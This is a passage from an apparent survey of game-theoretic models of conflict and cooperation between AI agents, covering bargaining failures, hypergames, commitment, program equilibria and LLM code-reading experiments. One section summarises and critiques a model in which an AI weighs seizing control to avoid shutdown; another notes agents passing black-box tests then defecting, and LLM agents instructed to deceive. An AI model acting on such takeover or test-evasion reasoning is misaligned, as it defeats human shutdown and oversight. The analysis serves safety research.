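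Fighting can eventually convey information that talking can't. In Slantchev's example, a state B can get territory worth $2.5 billion once its opponent believes that B is strong. Each battle costs B $0.1 billion if it is strong and $0.5 billion if it is weak. A weak B would therefore fight one battle to seem strong, but five battles would use up everything it could gain by pretending. Five battles cost a strong B only $0.5 billion, and it has to fight about that many before its opponent has good reason to believe it is strong.

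This fits the fact that the median war between states lasts less than six months, but it fits civil wars badly. Of the 123 civil wars that Slantchev counts between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted more than five years, and the two sides can hardly have needed that long to learn about each other. It also fits 1939 badly, because Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims.

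### Attacking before power shifts

Now suppose both agents, A and B, know everything about each other. They divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a fight in the first period takes the prize in both. A's chance of winning a fight is 0.3 in the first period but will be 0.8 in the second.

If B attacks today, it expects 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 before costs. If it waits, the most it can get is the whole prize today and 0.2 tomorrow, when A will be able to take 0.8 by force. That adds up to 1.2, so B attacks.

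This gap narrows if fighting reduces each agent's payoff. If the reduction is 0.05, attacking is worth 1.35 to B, while waiting is worth at most 1.25, because A would accept 0.75 tomorrow to avoid a fight. Both agents would still prefer a peaceful deal in which B gets 0.7 and A gets 0.3 in each period. But B knows that A could break the deal tomorrow and demand at least 0.75. A peaceful settlement would be possible if A could bind itself to the deal or limit its chance of winning tomorrow to 0.7 or less.

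An advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose each agent would normally win half the time and loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. If striking first raises an agent's chance of winning above 0.6, each agent expects more than half the prize from a surprise attack. No division can give both that much, and neither can credibly promise not to strike.

Moderately aligned agents can still fight for either reason. So far, neither agent has valued what the other gets. Suppose instead that each values the other's share at k times its own, as in the vector model, while the costs of fighting stay the same. In the private-information example, this makes no difference until k reaches 0.2, because B minds less about giving up its share and A demands more. At k = 0.5, A gambles only if h is above 0.57, and at k = 0.8 it has no reason to gamble. In the shifting-power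 example with costs of 0.05, B attacks only if k is below 0.5.

### A taxonomy of costly conflict

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, extended Fearon's explanations into a full taxonomy. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The taxonomy lists six causes of costly conflict between agents that maximise expected utility:

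| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| An agent has private information that it can't or won't disclose | A gambles on 0.9 and B's cost turns out to be low |
| An agent can't commit to a settlement | B attacks before A grows stronger |
| The agents can neither divide the prize nor draw lots for it | Two countries claim the same holy site |
| The agents are in a bad equilibrium although a good one exists | Two agents with the same goals both pick the worse option |
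| The agents miscoordinate | Both press in Chicken because each expects the other to yield |
| An agent fears that the other will punish cooperation | It refuses to cooperate in case doing so makes things worse |

Clifton argues informally that there are no other causes. The argument relies on a 2010 proof by Kalai and colleagues that agents who know the game can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. They must be able to make their commitments depend on each other's and to randomise jointly. If every equilibrium is bad, the agents must either lack one of these abilities or not fully know the game, in which case private information is the cause.

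Even if a good equilibrium exists, the agents may be in a bad equilibrium or in none. They may be in none because they are aiming at different good equilibria, as in Chicken, or because at least one agent isn't aiming at a good equilibrium. Clifton thinks only fear of punishment could explain the second case, and considers it implausible.

Drawing lots also depends on commitment. If the holy site is worth 1 and each country expects 0.4 from a war, both prefer a coin flip, which is worth 0.5. But after the flip, the loser has nothing and could still get 0.4 by fighting. Slantchev also points out that a country may make a prize indivisible to force the other side to give way, for example by declaring a city an eternal part of its territory. If both countries do this, they may be unable to settle peacefully.

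Some fights aren't costly for everyone. A purely spiteful agent wants the other's utility to be as low as possible, so it may prefer a fight to any settlement. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept less than the settlement it wanted. Clifton considers these extremes unlikely but thinks milder forms matter, because they shrink the bargaining range and so make the other causes more dangerous. In the earlier example where conflict destroyed a fifth of all power, lowering the cosine from 0 to −0.5 shrank the range from 0.2 to 0.07. An attraction to risk has a similar effect.

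### Does the taxonomy leave anything out?

The taxonomy doesn't need a separate category for the *cost of peace*, though Slantchev lists it as a separate cause of war. Keeping the peace may require costly efforts to stop a rival from growing stronger. Suppose two agents each have to spend 0.15 on deterrence in each of two periods, while a war would cost each of them 0.1 and end the need for deterrence. Peace then costs each agent 0.3, more than war. If the agents would be better off disarming together but can't trust each other to do it, this is a commitment problem. If they need the weapons whatever they agree, there may be no better outcome available, and the war doesn't count as a costly conflict in the taxonomy's sense.

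A more serious problem arises if the agents disagree about the odds. Suppose each thinks it would win with probability 0.7, and fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 0.1. Each expects 0.6 from a fight, so no division of a prize worth 1 satisfies both. If they have already told each other everything they know, further disclosure can't resolve the disagreement. They may be able to make commitments, but there is no settlement both would accept. Yet whatever division the fight produces, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand, because each would have avoided the 0.1 loss.

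Fearon excluded this case by assuming that rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that, under this assumption, rational agents can't knowingly disagree about the chance of victory. But Clifton's definition of rationality requires only that an agent maximise expected utility, which it can do without sharing its opponent's starting beliefs. The taxonomy therefore needs either to adopt Fearon's assumption or to add differing starting beliefs as a cause of conflict. This matters for AI because developers may train their agents on different data and give them different ways of estimating odds.

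Fearon set aside wars in which leaders choose to fight because the harm will fall on soldiers and citizens. An AI agent acting for a principal could likewise start a fight that harms the principal rather than itself. Under the taxonomy, such a fight is costly conflict only if the agents themselves would have preferred another outcome.

### Would advanced AI avoid these fights?

Advanced AI systems might solve the problem of private information by letting their opponents inspect copies of them. Being able to prove their strength may even be enough to make all of them disclose it. In the example with h, a low-cost B would prove that its cost is 0.1 and get 0.4 without a fight. A would infer that any B offering no proof has a high cost, so A would demand 0.9 and get it, also without a fight.

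This reasoning, known as *unraveling*, can fail if an agent can't prove its strength without also revealing a weakness. For example, a state might have to show its rival a secret weapon that the rival could then learn to defeat. Conditional disclosure, where an agent reveals information only if the other commits to a particular agreement, could help. But even very capable systems may be limited in what they can disclose. Clifton suggests that the only way to find out how willing a complex AI civilisation is to fight may be to run simulations of it that use a lot of resources, and that others may be unable to verify that its disclosures are true.

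AI systems might also become better at commitment. Two of them could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, an idea known as a *value handshake*. This would solve the shifting-power problem and let agents draw lots for an indivisible prize and stick to the result. However, systems that stop to redesign themselves may fall behind their rivals. Early systems may also be able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves. If so, they may be little better than people at solving these problems when such conflicts first become possible.

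Partial improvements in agents' ability to make credible commitments or disclose information could make conflict more damaging. An agent whose commitments are somewhat more credible may make more threats, and some of those will fail and have to be carried out. Clifton therefore doesn't assume that such improvements will reduce the total damage from conflict.

Neither ability removes miscoordination. Agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to, and even perfectly credible commitments can clash. This cause of conflict seems the hardest to remove through capability alone, though agents can soften such clashes by agreeing on fallback procedures.

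Greater capability doesn't remove spite either. An AI system might learn spite if its training rewards it for scoring higher than its opponents, because lowering an opponent's score then helps as much as raising its own. It might also pick up human biases that make conflict more likely, including ones that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. Clifton proposes finding and removing the training environments that reward such preferences, and testing directly for conflict-prone behaviour.

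### When an informed helper does harm

Disclosure prevented a fight in the example with h, but it can also leave the disclosing side worse off. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI knows which, wants to help the defender, and can prove the defender's strength publicly. The attacker knows that the AI is there. The payoffs are as follows, with the defender's first:

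| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so it chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the AI, a strong defender's strength becomes public and the attacker does not attack. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of −3.5.

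Private advice can backfire too. In another example, a defender can guess which of two equally likely states is the true one, or decline to guess. The defender loses 10 if it guesses wrong. Without help, the defender declines, the attacker's best response is fairly mild, and the defender gets 3. An AI that privately tells the defender the true state makes guessing worthwhile. The attacker anticipates this and switches to its other action, and the defender gets only 2.

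Both results depend on the AI being unable to commit to silence. Once it knows the facts, speaking up helps a strong defender or an uncertain guesser, so nobody would believe an earlier promise to say nothing. If the AI could make that promise credible, the defender would do as well as it would without the AI. The attacker also has to know that the AI exists. These constructed games show that a well-meaning and competent helper can do harm, but not how often one would.

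### Agents that are playing different games

Besides disagreeing about the odds, one agent may not know about an action that is open to the other, or may misjudge what the other wants. Peter Bennett introduced *hypergames* in the 1970s to model such situations. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) distinguishes three levels of hypergame. At level 0, everyone knows the same game. At level 1, each player has its own subjective game and assumes that the others share it. At level 2, each player has its own subjective game and beliefs about what game the others think they are playing.

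Hypergames, in which players may perceive the game differently, require new solution concepts. An outcome is a *strong* hypergame equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every player's subjective game. It is a *weak* hypergame equilibrium if each player's action is part of some Nash equilibrium of that player's subjective game, even if the players have different equilibria in mind.

The standard example is the fall of France in 1940. French commanders chose between reinforcing the Maginot Line, their fortifications on the German border, and reinforcing the north. They didn't consider a German attack through the Ardennes forest, because the terrain was so difficult. The full game looks like this, with Germany's ranking of each outcome first and higher numbers better:

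| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks in the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Germany attacks through the Ardennes** | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

In the smaller game that the French saw, without the bottom row and the right-hand column, attacking in the north is always better for Germany. Reinforcing the north is France's best response, so the French choice was reasonable given what they knew. But the full game doesn't explain the German choice, because in its only pure equilibrium Germany attacks in the north and France counter-attacks in the Ardennes. In the analysis by Trencsenyi's program, the Ardennes attack makes sense if Germany knew that France would reinforce the north, because Germany's payoff is then 5 instead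 of 3. Bennett and Dando had reached the same conclusion in 1979.

The program in *Hypergame Rationalisability* works backwards from an outcome to beliefs that would justify it. This can explain a surprise after the event, but many different beliefs may fit. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the program could give each player one of four social attitudes, it found 16 level-2 hypergames in which both players cooperate. These cases also change what the players want rather than what they know, so they are closer to a different game than to a misunderstanding. The program handles only two players who each act once. It is one of many approaches. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) found 36 papers that use layered beliefs of this kind, 11 that use a separate normal-form version and 2 that combine the two.

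*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposed that agents should agree on a common model before they bargain. In its example, two agents play a game of Chicken, each with a slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. Each plays its part in whichever of the two pure equilibria it estimates to have the higher total welfare. Since their errors are independent, they pick different equilibria half the time. In half of those cases both yield. In the other half neither does, so they collide in a quarter of all games, although each is trying to reach the best outcome for the pair.

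Under the proposal, the agents report their estimates to each other, average them and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game. Each has a reason to bias its report in its own favour. To discourage this, an agent refuses to cooperate if the other's report is too far from its own, and both then return to their default strategies. Honest agents' estimates will sometimes differ by that much, so agreement can fail even when nobody lies.

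A shared model can also be wrong. Clifton gives the example of agents that underestimate the chance of a false alarm and agree to keep nuclear weapons on a hair trigger. The agents may also agree on a model in which fighting is an equilibrium, and if there are several equilibria, they still have to choose between them. The proposal replaces a disagreement about the facts with a negotiation about them, which helps only if the agents gain more from a common model than from distorting it.

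### Promising restraint before gaining an advantage

The shifting-power problem could become severe if one country expects to develop much more powerful AI than its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other states that it wouldn't use such AI to threaten their survival. They focus on a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get one's way in every domain and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt AI will provide one, but rivals who fear that outcome might still attack to prevent it.

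In one model, state A will gain an advantage over state B unless B starts a preventive war, in which each side loses c. B doesn't know whether A is aggressive, and would gain V by using the advantage against B, or restrained, and would gain nothing. If A uses its advantage, B loses L, which is more than c. Before B decides whether to start a war, A can send a costly signal.

A *sunk cost*, which A pays whatever happens later, can't show B that A is restrained. Suppose c = 10 and V = 30. A restrained state would pay up to 10 to avoid a war. An aggressive state would pay up to 40, because it avoids the war and also gains 30 afterwards. An aggressive state would therefore match any payment that a restrained state is willing to make.

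*Tying hands*, where A incurs a penalty only if it breaks its promise, works if the penalty is at least V. Even an aggressive state then keeps its promise, so B doesn't need to know which kind of state it faces. But a penalty that large is hard to find. Damage to a country's reputation may matter little once it dominates all the others, and a sum that seems enormous today may be trivial to an economy transformed by AI.

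Patell and Guest suggest more concrete penalties and constraints, which they describe as speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. It could also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or train its AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Rivals would have to verify all of this and be confident that no secret systems existed.

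A's intentions can also change after the signal. If a restrained A becomes aggressive with probability p, B expects to lose pL by waiting, so it waits only if p is at most c/L. With c = 10 and L = 50, the limit is 20 per cent. If B's survival is at stake and L is 1,000, the limit falls to 1 per cent. This assumes that the penalty doesn't stop A once it becomes aggressive. A penalty of at least V would, so changing intentions undermine tied hands only if they also raise V above the penalty, for example because new leaders value dominance more.

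Uncertainty makes reassurance easier. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that A would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that A would then use it. The overall risk is 12.5 per cent, below the 20 per cent limit, so B waits even without a signal. Patell and Guest think that real governments will have such doubts, and that modest measures could then be enough.

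### The confrontation game

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a conflict between an AI system and the people who can shut it down. The AI gets a reward of 1 in every period it operates and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per period. In each period, people shut it down with probability p. The AI can instead seize control at a one-time loss of C, which always succeeds and prevents any later shutdown.

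Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) to the AI, and seizing control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The AI therefore does better by seizing control if C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 1 per cent, C* is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to remove a small risk of shutdown. With γ = 0.9 and p = 10 per cent, C* is about 3.7. With γ = 0.5 and p = 50 per cent, C* is negative, so the AI wouldn't seize control even if it gave up no reward to do so.

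Saklakov then lets the authorities choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. The main theorem holds that no stable peace exists if the AI gains or breaks even by seizing control. The authorities expect the AI to fight, so they act first. If the AI would lose by seizing control, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. Making the AI aligned corresponds to making C very large. (When the AI exactly breaks even, trust and cooperation is in fact still a Nash equilibrium by the usual definition, since neither side gains by changing its action alone.)

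The result depends heavily on the assumption that takeover always succeeds. If a failed takeover left the AI with nothing, then with γ = 0.99, p = 1 per cent and C = 1, the AI would need a better than 52 per cent chance of success for fighting to be the better choice.

The theorem also treats p as fixed, even when the authorities trust the AI. If trusting it meant never shutting it down, cooperation would be worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in the main example. Seizing control would be worth at most 99, so the AI would have no reason to fight. Even cutting p from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers C* from 48.75 to about 8. The conflict in this model is therefore partly a commitment problem, because the AI would cooperate if people could credibly promise to leave it running.

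People may have good reasons not to make that promise. An AI that nobody can shut down could do serious harm without seizing control, and people might badly regret a promise made before they understood its goals. The model assigns no payoff to such harm and doesn't let the two sides bargain over compromises such as a limited period of operation or compensation for accepting shutdown. Its threshold is useful for calculating how patience, shutdown risk and the losses from fighting trade off, but it doesn't show that conflict with a misaligned AI is inevitable.

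## Agents that can read each other's programs

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma on the cluster, both agents pad their requests, even if they have promised each other not to. But software agents, unlike people, may be able to let others read the code that will make their decision.

In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the text of the other programs, then outputs an action in the original game. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this new game, so no player can gain by changing only their own program. McAfee and Howard described such programs in the 1980s. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) named the idea and proved a general theorem about it. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

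### Cooperating only with exact copies

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the two texts. If the other program is identical to itself, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), cooperation becomes an equilibrium:

1. If both agents submit this program, the texts match. Both programs cooperate and each agent gets 3.
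2. If the laboratory's agent submits anything else, the texts differ, so the weather agent's program defects.
3. Against a defector, the laboratory's agent gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Either is worse than 3.
4. The same is true for the weather agent, so neither gains by changing its program.

Defecting is still the better reply to any fixed action. But the weather agent's action is no longer fixed, because its program responds if the laboratory's agent switches to defection. This holds only if the program the other side reads is the one that runs. If an agent could swap programs after the inspection, showing its code would be no more binding than a promise.

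The equilibrium is fragile because the programs compare text, not behaviour. If two developers independently write the same rule but name a variable differently, their programs defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compared a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A developer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but only ones the developer already knew about.

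### Cooperating after finding a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't. As long as the formal system it uses proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule.

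Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, resolves this. It shows that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove the conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway, and can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This is surprising because the conditional sounds trivial.

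Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose the statement has a proof. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and the statement is true.
2. Step 1 follows directly from the two programs' code, so the formal system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate.
4. Since a proof exists, both programs find it and cooperate.

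The argument works even if the two programs are in different programming languages. It favours cooperation because the programs try to prove that the other will cooperate. A more trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, because the same argument now proves that both defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) collects surprises of this kind and lists ten open problems.

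One of those problems was what happens when FairBot meets the trusting program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) solved it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code produces the trusting program. The same swap turns any proof about the two programs into an equally long proof about their swapped versions. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. With our payoffs, FairBot's side gets 5 and the other gets 0.

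Duclaux and colleagues wrote their framework in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the code, which runs to about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers determined the result for 69 of the 78 possible pairings of 12 programs, including each program paired with itself. The other nine depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs have to be.

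No program can search through infinitely many proofs, so a usable FairBot has to stop at some maximum proof length. Critch proved in 2019 that two such programs still cooperate if the maximum is large enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it scores 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' *PrudentBot* avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

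### Cooperating after a simulation

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible in practice to prove anything useful about a large neural network. A program could instead run the other program and see what it does. But if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes.

Two programs that simulate each other can end up in an endless loop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small amount of randomness. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but sooner or later one of them cooperates without simulating anything. Each simulation above it then copies that move, so both original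 programs cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 steps on average.

An agent that always defects against this program gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. It would get 3 by cooperating. Oesterheld likened the program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. This program copies the opponent's move in a simulation instead of its move in a previous round.

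Developers might choose different methods, so it matters whether the resulting programs can cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program can. PrudentBot needs a slight change, because the simulating program occasionally cooperates even with a constant defector. The table shows what each program does against different opponents:

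| Program | An exact copy | The other proof-based or simulating programs | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulating program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects with probability 1 − ε |

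Simulation is harder with three agents. If each program simulates the other two with probability 0.95, every run starts 1.9 new runs on average, and the number of simulations can grow without end.

Simulating only one opponent at a time doesn't always work either. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three agents get 6 each if they all cooperate. If only agent 2 defects, it gets 11. If agent 3 retaliates by defecting too, agent 2 still gets 8. Defection becomes unprofitable only if agent 1 also punishes agent 2, which reduces agent 2's payoff to 5. But if agent 1 simulates only agent 3 and sees it defect, agent 1 can't tell whether agent 3 defected first or was punishing agent 2.

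Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when the simulations stop. Each program can then simulate all the others at earlier steps and identify which defected first, much as a player in a repeated game can look back over past rounds.

### Many equilibria, including bad ones

Tennenholtz's general result is called a *folk theorem*, as are similar results about repeated games. A player's *threat point* is the most it can get when all the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible. A combination of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing their strategies independently and each player gets at least its threat point.

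The proof extends the copy-matching program. If all the programs' texts match, each program plays its part in the chosen outcome. If one player's text differs, the others keep that player's payoff as low as they can.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent's threat point is 1, so the theorem allows mutual cooperation but also much less equal outcomes. Suppose the shared program makes the laboratory's agent always cooperate and the weather agent defect two-thirds of the time. On average, the laboratory's agent then gets 1 and the weather agent gets 4.33. This is an equilibrium, because if the laboratory's agent submitted any other program, the weather agent's program would always defect and the laboratory's agent would get at most 1.

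Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If the weather agent's program defects no matter what it reads, the laboratory's agent can do no better than to defect too.

Readable code therefore makes good outcomes possible but doesn't determine which one the agents reach. In Chicken, each agent might submit a copy-matching program for the equilibrium in which the other yields. Because the programs' texts would differ, each program would punish the other by pressing, and both agents would get 0 unless the programs had some way to renegotiate.

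Some of these equilibria are also harder to reach with more flexible programs. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation-based programs with shared random numbers can achieve any outcome that gives every player more than its threat point. Without them, no simulation-based program can achieve every outcome the folk theorem allows.

The people that agents serve may also not want them to cooperate. Even an ordinary conditional commitment can harm outsiders. For example, when competing shops all promise to match each other's prices, none gains customers by cutting its own. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, such promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice.

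### Revealing information only to those who agree

In the models so far, every agent knows all the payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the theory to agents with private information, one of the main causes of conflict discussed in the previous section.

An agent may not want to prove its strength if the proof would also reveal a weakness. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, inspectors assessing a country's army would also discover its weak point. In the earlier example of agents A and B, a low-cost B could get 0.4 either by fighting or by proving its cost. Suppose the proof also lets A attack a weak point, reducing B's payoff by 0.3. Disclosure would then give B only 0.1, so B doesn't disclose, and if A gambles that B's cost is high, they fight.

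DiGiovanni and Clifton let each agent disclose information only if the other makes certain commitments. B's program could reveal its cost only if A's program were committed to leaving the weak point alone and giving a low-cost B between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize. Both agents would prefer this to fighting.

In general, each agent submits a commitment that covers both what it will reveal and how it will act. If all the commitments match, the agents reveal everything to each other and carry out the agreement. If one agent submits something else, the others share their information only among themselves and punish that agent. Each agent's commitment depends on the others' commitments rather than on what they have already revealed, so no agent has to reveal its information first.

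DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that agents of this kind can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least what it would expect under punishment. Efficient here means Pareto efficient given all the facts, including those originally private. At least one such outcome always exists, because the agents can start from an equilibrium without disclosure and, for each combination of private facts, move to an efficient outcome that makes none of them worse off.

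The result has demanding assumptions:

- Each agent's commitment is binding, and the others can read it and make their own commitments depend on it.
- Agents can prove their private information or withhold it, but can't fake it.
- They can reveal it to some agents and hide it from others.
- Before learning their private information, they agree on how likely each possibility is.
- They all trust a shared source of random numbers.
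- They submit commitments to the same agreement.

Assuming shared probabilities excludes conflicts that arise from different starting beliefs, and assuming a common agreement leaves the problem of choosing among equilibria unsolved.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a simulation-based program that doesn't require exact copies. It forms only an approximate equilibrium, because it occasionally cooperates without checking the others. If it does so with probability 0.01, their theorem implies that a player can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game by deviating.

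An agent that shares its code might also reveal its private information. To avoid this, it could keep that information in a separate module and show only the module that makes decisions. Copies of the agents could also inspect each other inside a secure box that releases only what their commitments allow. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that present AI systems lack the transparency and ability to commit that the model requires, and presented it as an ideal.

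### When agents can see only part of the code

Real agents will usually know less about each other than program games assume. An agent might send another test questions without seeing how it works, or might know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program the probabilities of facing different opponents, instead of its opponent's code.

Information about another agent's program provably makes no difference if agents can deviate without detection. Suppose each agent can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other agent but takes any action the first agent chooses. The only pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game. Black-box tests have this weakness if an agent can tell a test from the real interaction, because it can pass every test and then defect.

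The experiments used eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1. Two of the programs always took the same action, four simulated how the opponent treats other programs, and two searched for proofs.

With full transparency, mutual cooperation occurred always, 61 per cent of the time, or never, depending on the equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which a program becomes more common if it earns more than average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs that cooperate with everyone except one particular opponent, the share reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent.

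To study partial transparency, they varied two quantities. *Transparency*, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. *Caution* is how sure a program has to be before it cooperates. With a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that the opponent is a program it would cooperate with under full transparency.

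A program's information came from one of two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals made programs that act alike hard to tell apart, and code signals did the same for programs with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
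| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

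These exact numbers apply only to this small set of handwritten programs. They also depend on how one treats the pairings whose outcomes turn on the unsolved question about proof length. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the proofs in question are too long for the programs to find. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold for each level of caution. Duclaux and colleagues did not prove that more transparency always helps.

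The vector model can't represent this change. In these experiments, the correlation between the players' payoffs is −0.6 at every level of transparency, and the players are equally powerful. Yet a small increase in transparency takes them from certain defection to certain cooperation. The payoff table also stays the same, unlike in the rearranged Prisoner's Dilemma discussed earlier, where the outcome improved because the agents' actions led to different payoffs.

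In the terms of Sourbut and colleagues' delegation games, readable code raises the agents' collective capability from 0 to 1 without changing their alignment. The vectors also don't determine how the agents share the gains. The underlying game is completely symmetric, yet it has an equilibrium worth 1 to the laboratory's agent and 4.33 to the weather agent.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

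An agent can also use a language model to read another agent's program, though this is less exact than proof or repeated simulation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models do this by giving them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

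The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. When they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84.2 per cent of the time. The models had more trouble with strategies that use randomness. The test is easier than a program game, because the opponent is fixed and doesn't read anything.

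Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a language model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code. Before writing the next program, each agent could study its opponent's last one. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

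The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two if the opponent takes a coin of that colour.

In general, all three kinds of agent scored highest against cooperative opponents. The deceptive agents and the plain maximisers exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' tactics. The deceptive agents tried exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

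The researchers used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the plain maximisers took over whatever the starting mix of agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up either all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix.

This is only weak evidence that reading code produced the cooperation. The programs relied most on their opponents' code in the first stage, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves and don't need to read code. A single-round game would test the theory more directly, because the programs would have no past moves to respond to.

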